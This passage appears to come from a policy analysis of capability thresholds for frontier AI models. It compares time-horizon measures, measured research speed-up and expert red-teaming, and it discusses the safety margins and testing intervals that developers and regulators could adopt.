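A developer can measure whether research is going faster instead of judging whether a model could automate it. That measurement reflects judgment, context and everything else that benchmarks leave out. But the threshold is crossed only once the acceleration has begun, and OpenAI calls its own version a lagging indicator.

The pace of progress is also hard to measure. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled in a year, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The central estimate equals Anthropic's threshold of a doubling, although Anthropic compares progress with a period before AI contributed much, not simply with the previous year. The interval is too wide to show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

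Even a perfect measurement of the pace of progress would leave its cause uncertain. AI could make research much faster while new ideas become harder to find, so that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided in July that this case would not cross its threshold, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The table compares the options.

| Basis for the threshold | How it could miss a danger | How it could trigger too early | Best use |
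|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled horizon | Weak skills offset a dangerous one | Checkable tasks dominate the suite | Prompting further tests |
| Separate horizons | Success is too high to fit a curve | The highest estimate is high by chance | Choosing which dangers to test first |
| Named critical tasks | The list is too short or omits the right task | The model saw the answers in training | Main trigger for specific harms |
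| Expert red-teaming | Experts run out of time or ideas | Experts read too much into one success | Harms without a fixed test |
| Measured speed-up | It appears only after research accelerates | More staff or computing power caused it | Confirming that AI is automating research |

### How large a margin

Every measure in the table has errors, so a developer should act before its best estimate reaches the safety threshold. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 66 hours, 5.5 times the estimate. With errors of that size, a developer would have to act at a measured horizon of about 7 hours to be confident that the true horizon was below 40 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that is about nine months before the measured horizon reaches 40 hours.

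Models also improve between tests. If assessments are six months apart, horizons could grow by another factor of 3.2 at that pace, and allowing for this would lower the trigger to a little over 2 hours. Halting development at that level would delay many harmless models, so it makes more sense to use the trigger to start further tests.

Nobody knows how to set these margins precisely. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in scale between tested models and a threshold. Anthropic dropped the number in 2024 because the science of evaluation was not good enough to predict the right size with confidence. A simpler approach, shown in OpenAI's announcement of 7 August, is to act once the evidence can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so small test sets count against a release rather than for it.

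### Time as an early warning

The case for keeping a trigger based on human time is that it is easy to apply and gives early warning. Evaluators already measure horizons for most leading models. At the current pace, models would reach a trigger set at a quarter of the task length that worries a regulator about seven months before they reach the full length. A false alarm would lead only to some extra testing. Anthropic's current policy also leaves room for such a trigger, suggesting that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible.

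The case against fixed lengths is that they soon become obsolete. GPT-5 reached the bottom of Anthropic's 2–8 hour range in August 2025, and six months later Opus 4.6 was past the top. Once models have passed a checkpoint, evaluators can't use it to distinguish between them, and they may not be able to measure the next one reliably.

A model can also stay below a time-based trigger and still be dangerous. If RLVR has made one dangerous kind of task easy, the model's general time horizon might not rise enough to reach the trigger. Anthropic's old checkpoint carried this risk because staying below it was enough to rule out the research thresholds. Crossing a time-based trigger should therefore start the critical-task tests, but staying below it should not be a reason to skip them.

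A trigger based on relative improvement would stay useful longer than a fixed threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment when a model's performance in risky domains improved by the amount expected from a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements. A regulator could require new critical-task tests whenever the horizon in any dangerous domain doubled. Where nobody can measure the horizon, it could set a fixed maximum interval between tests.
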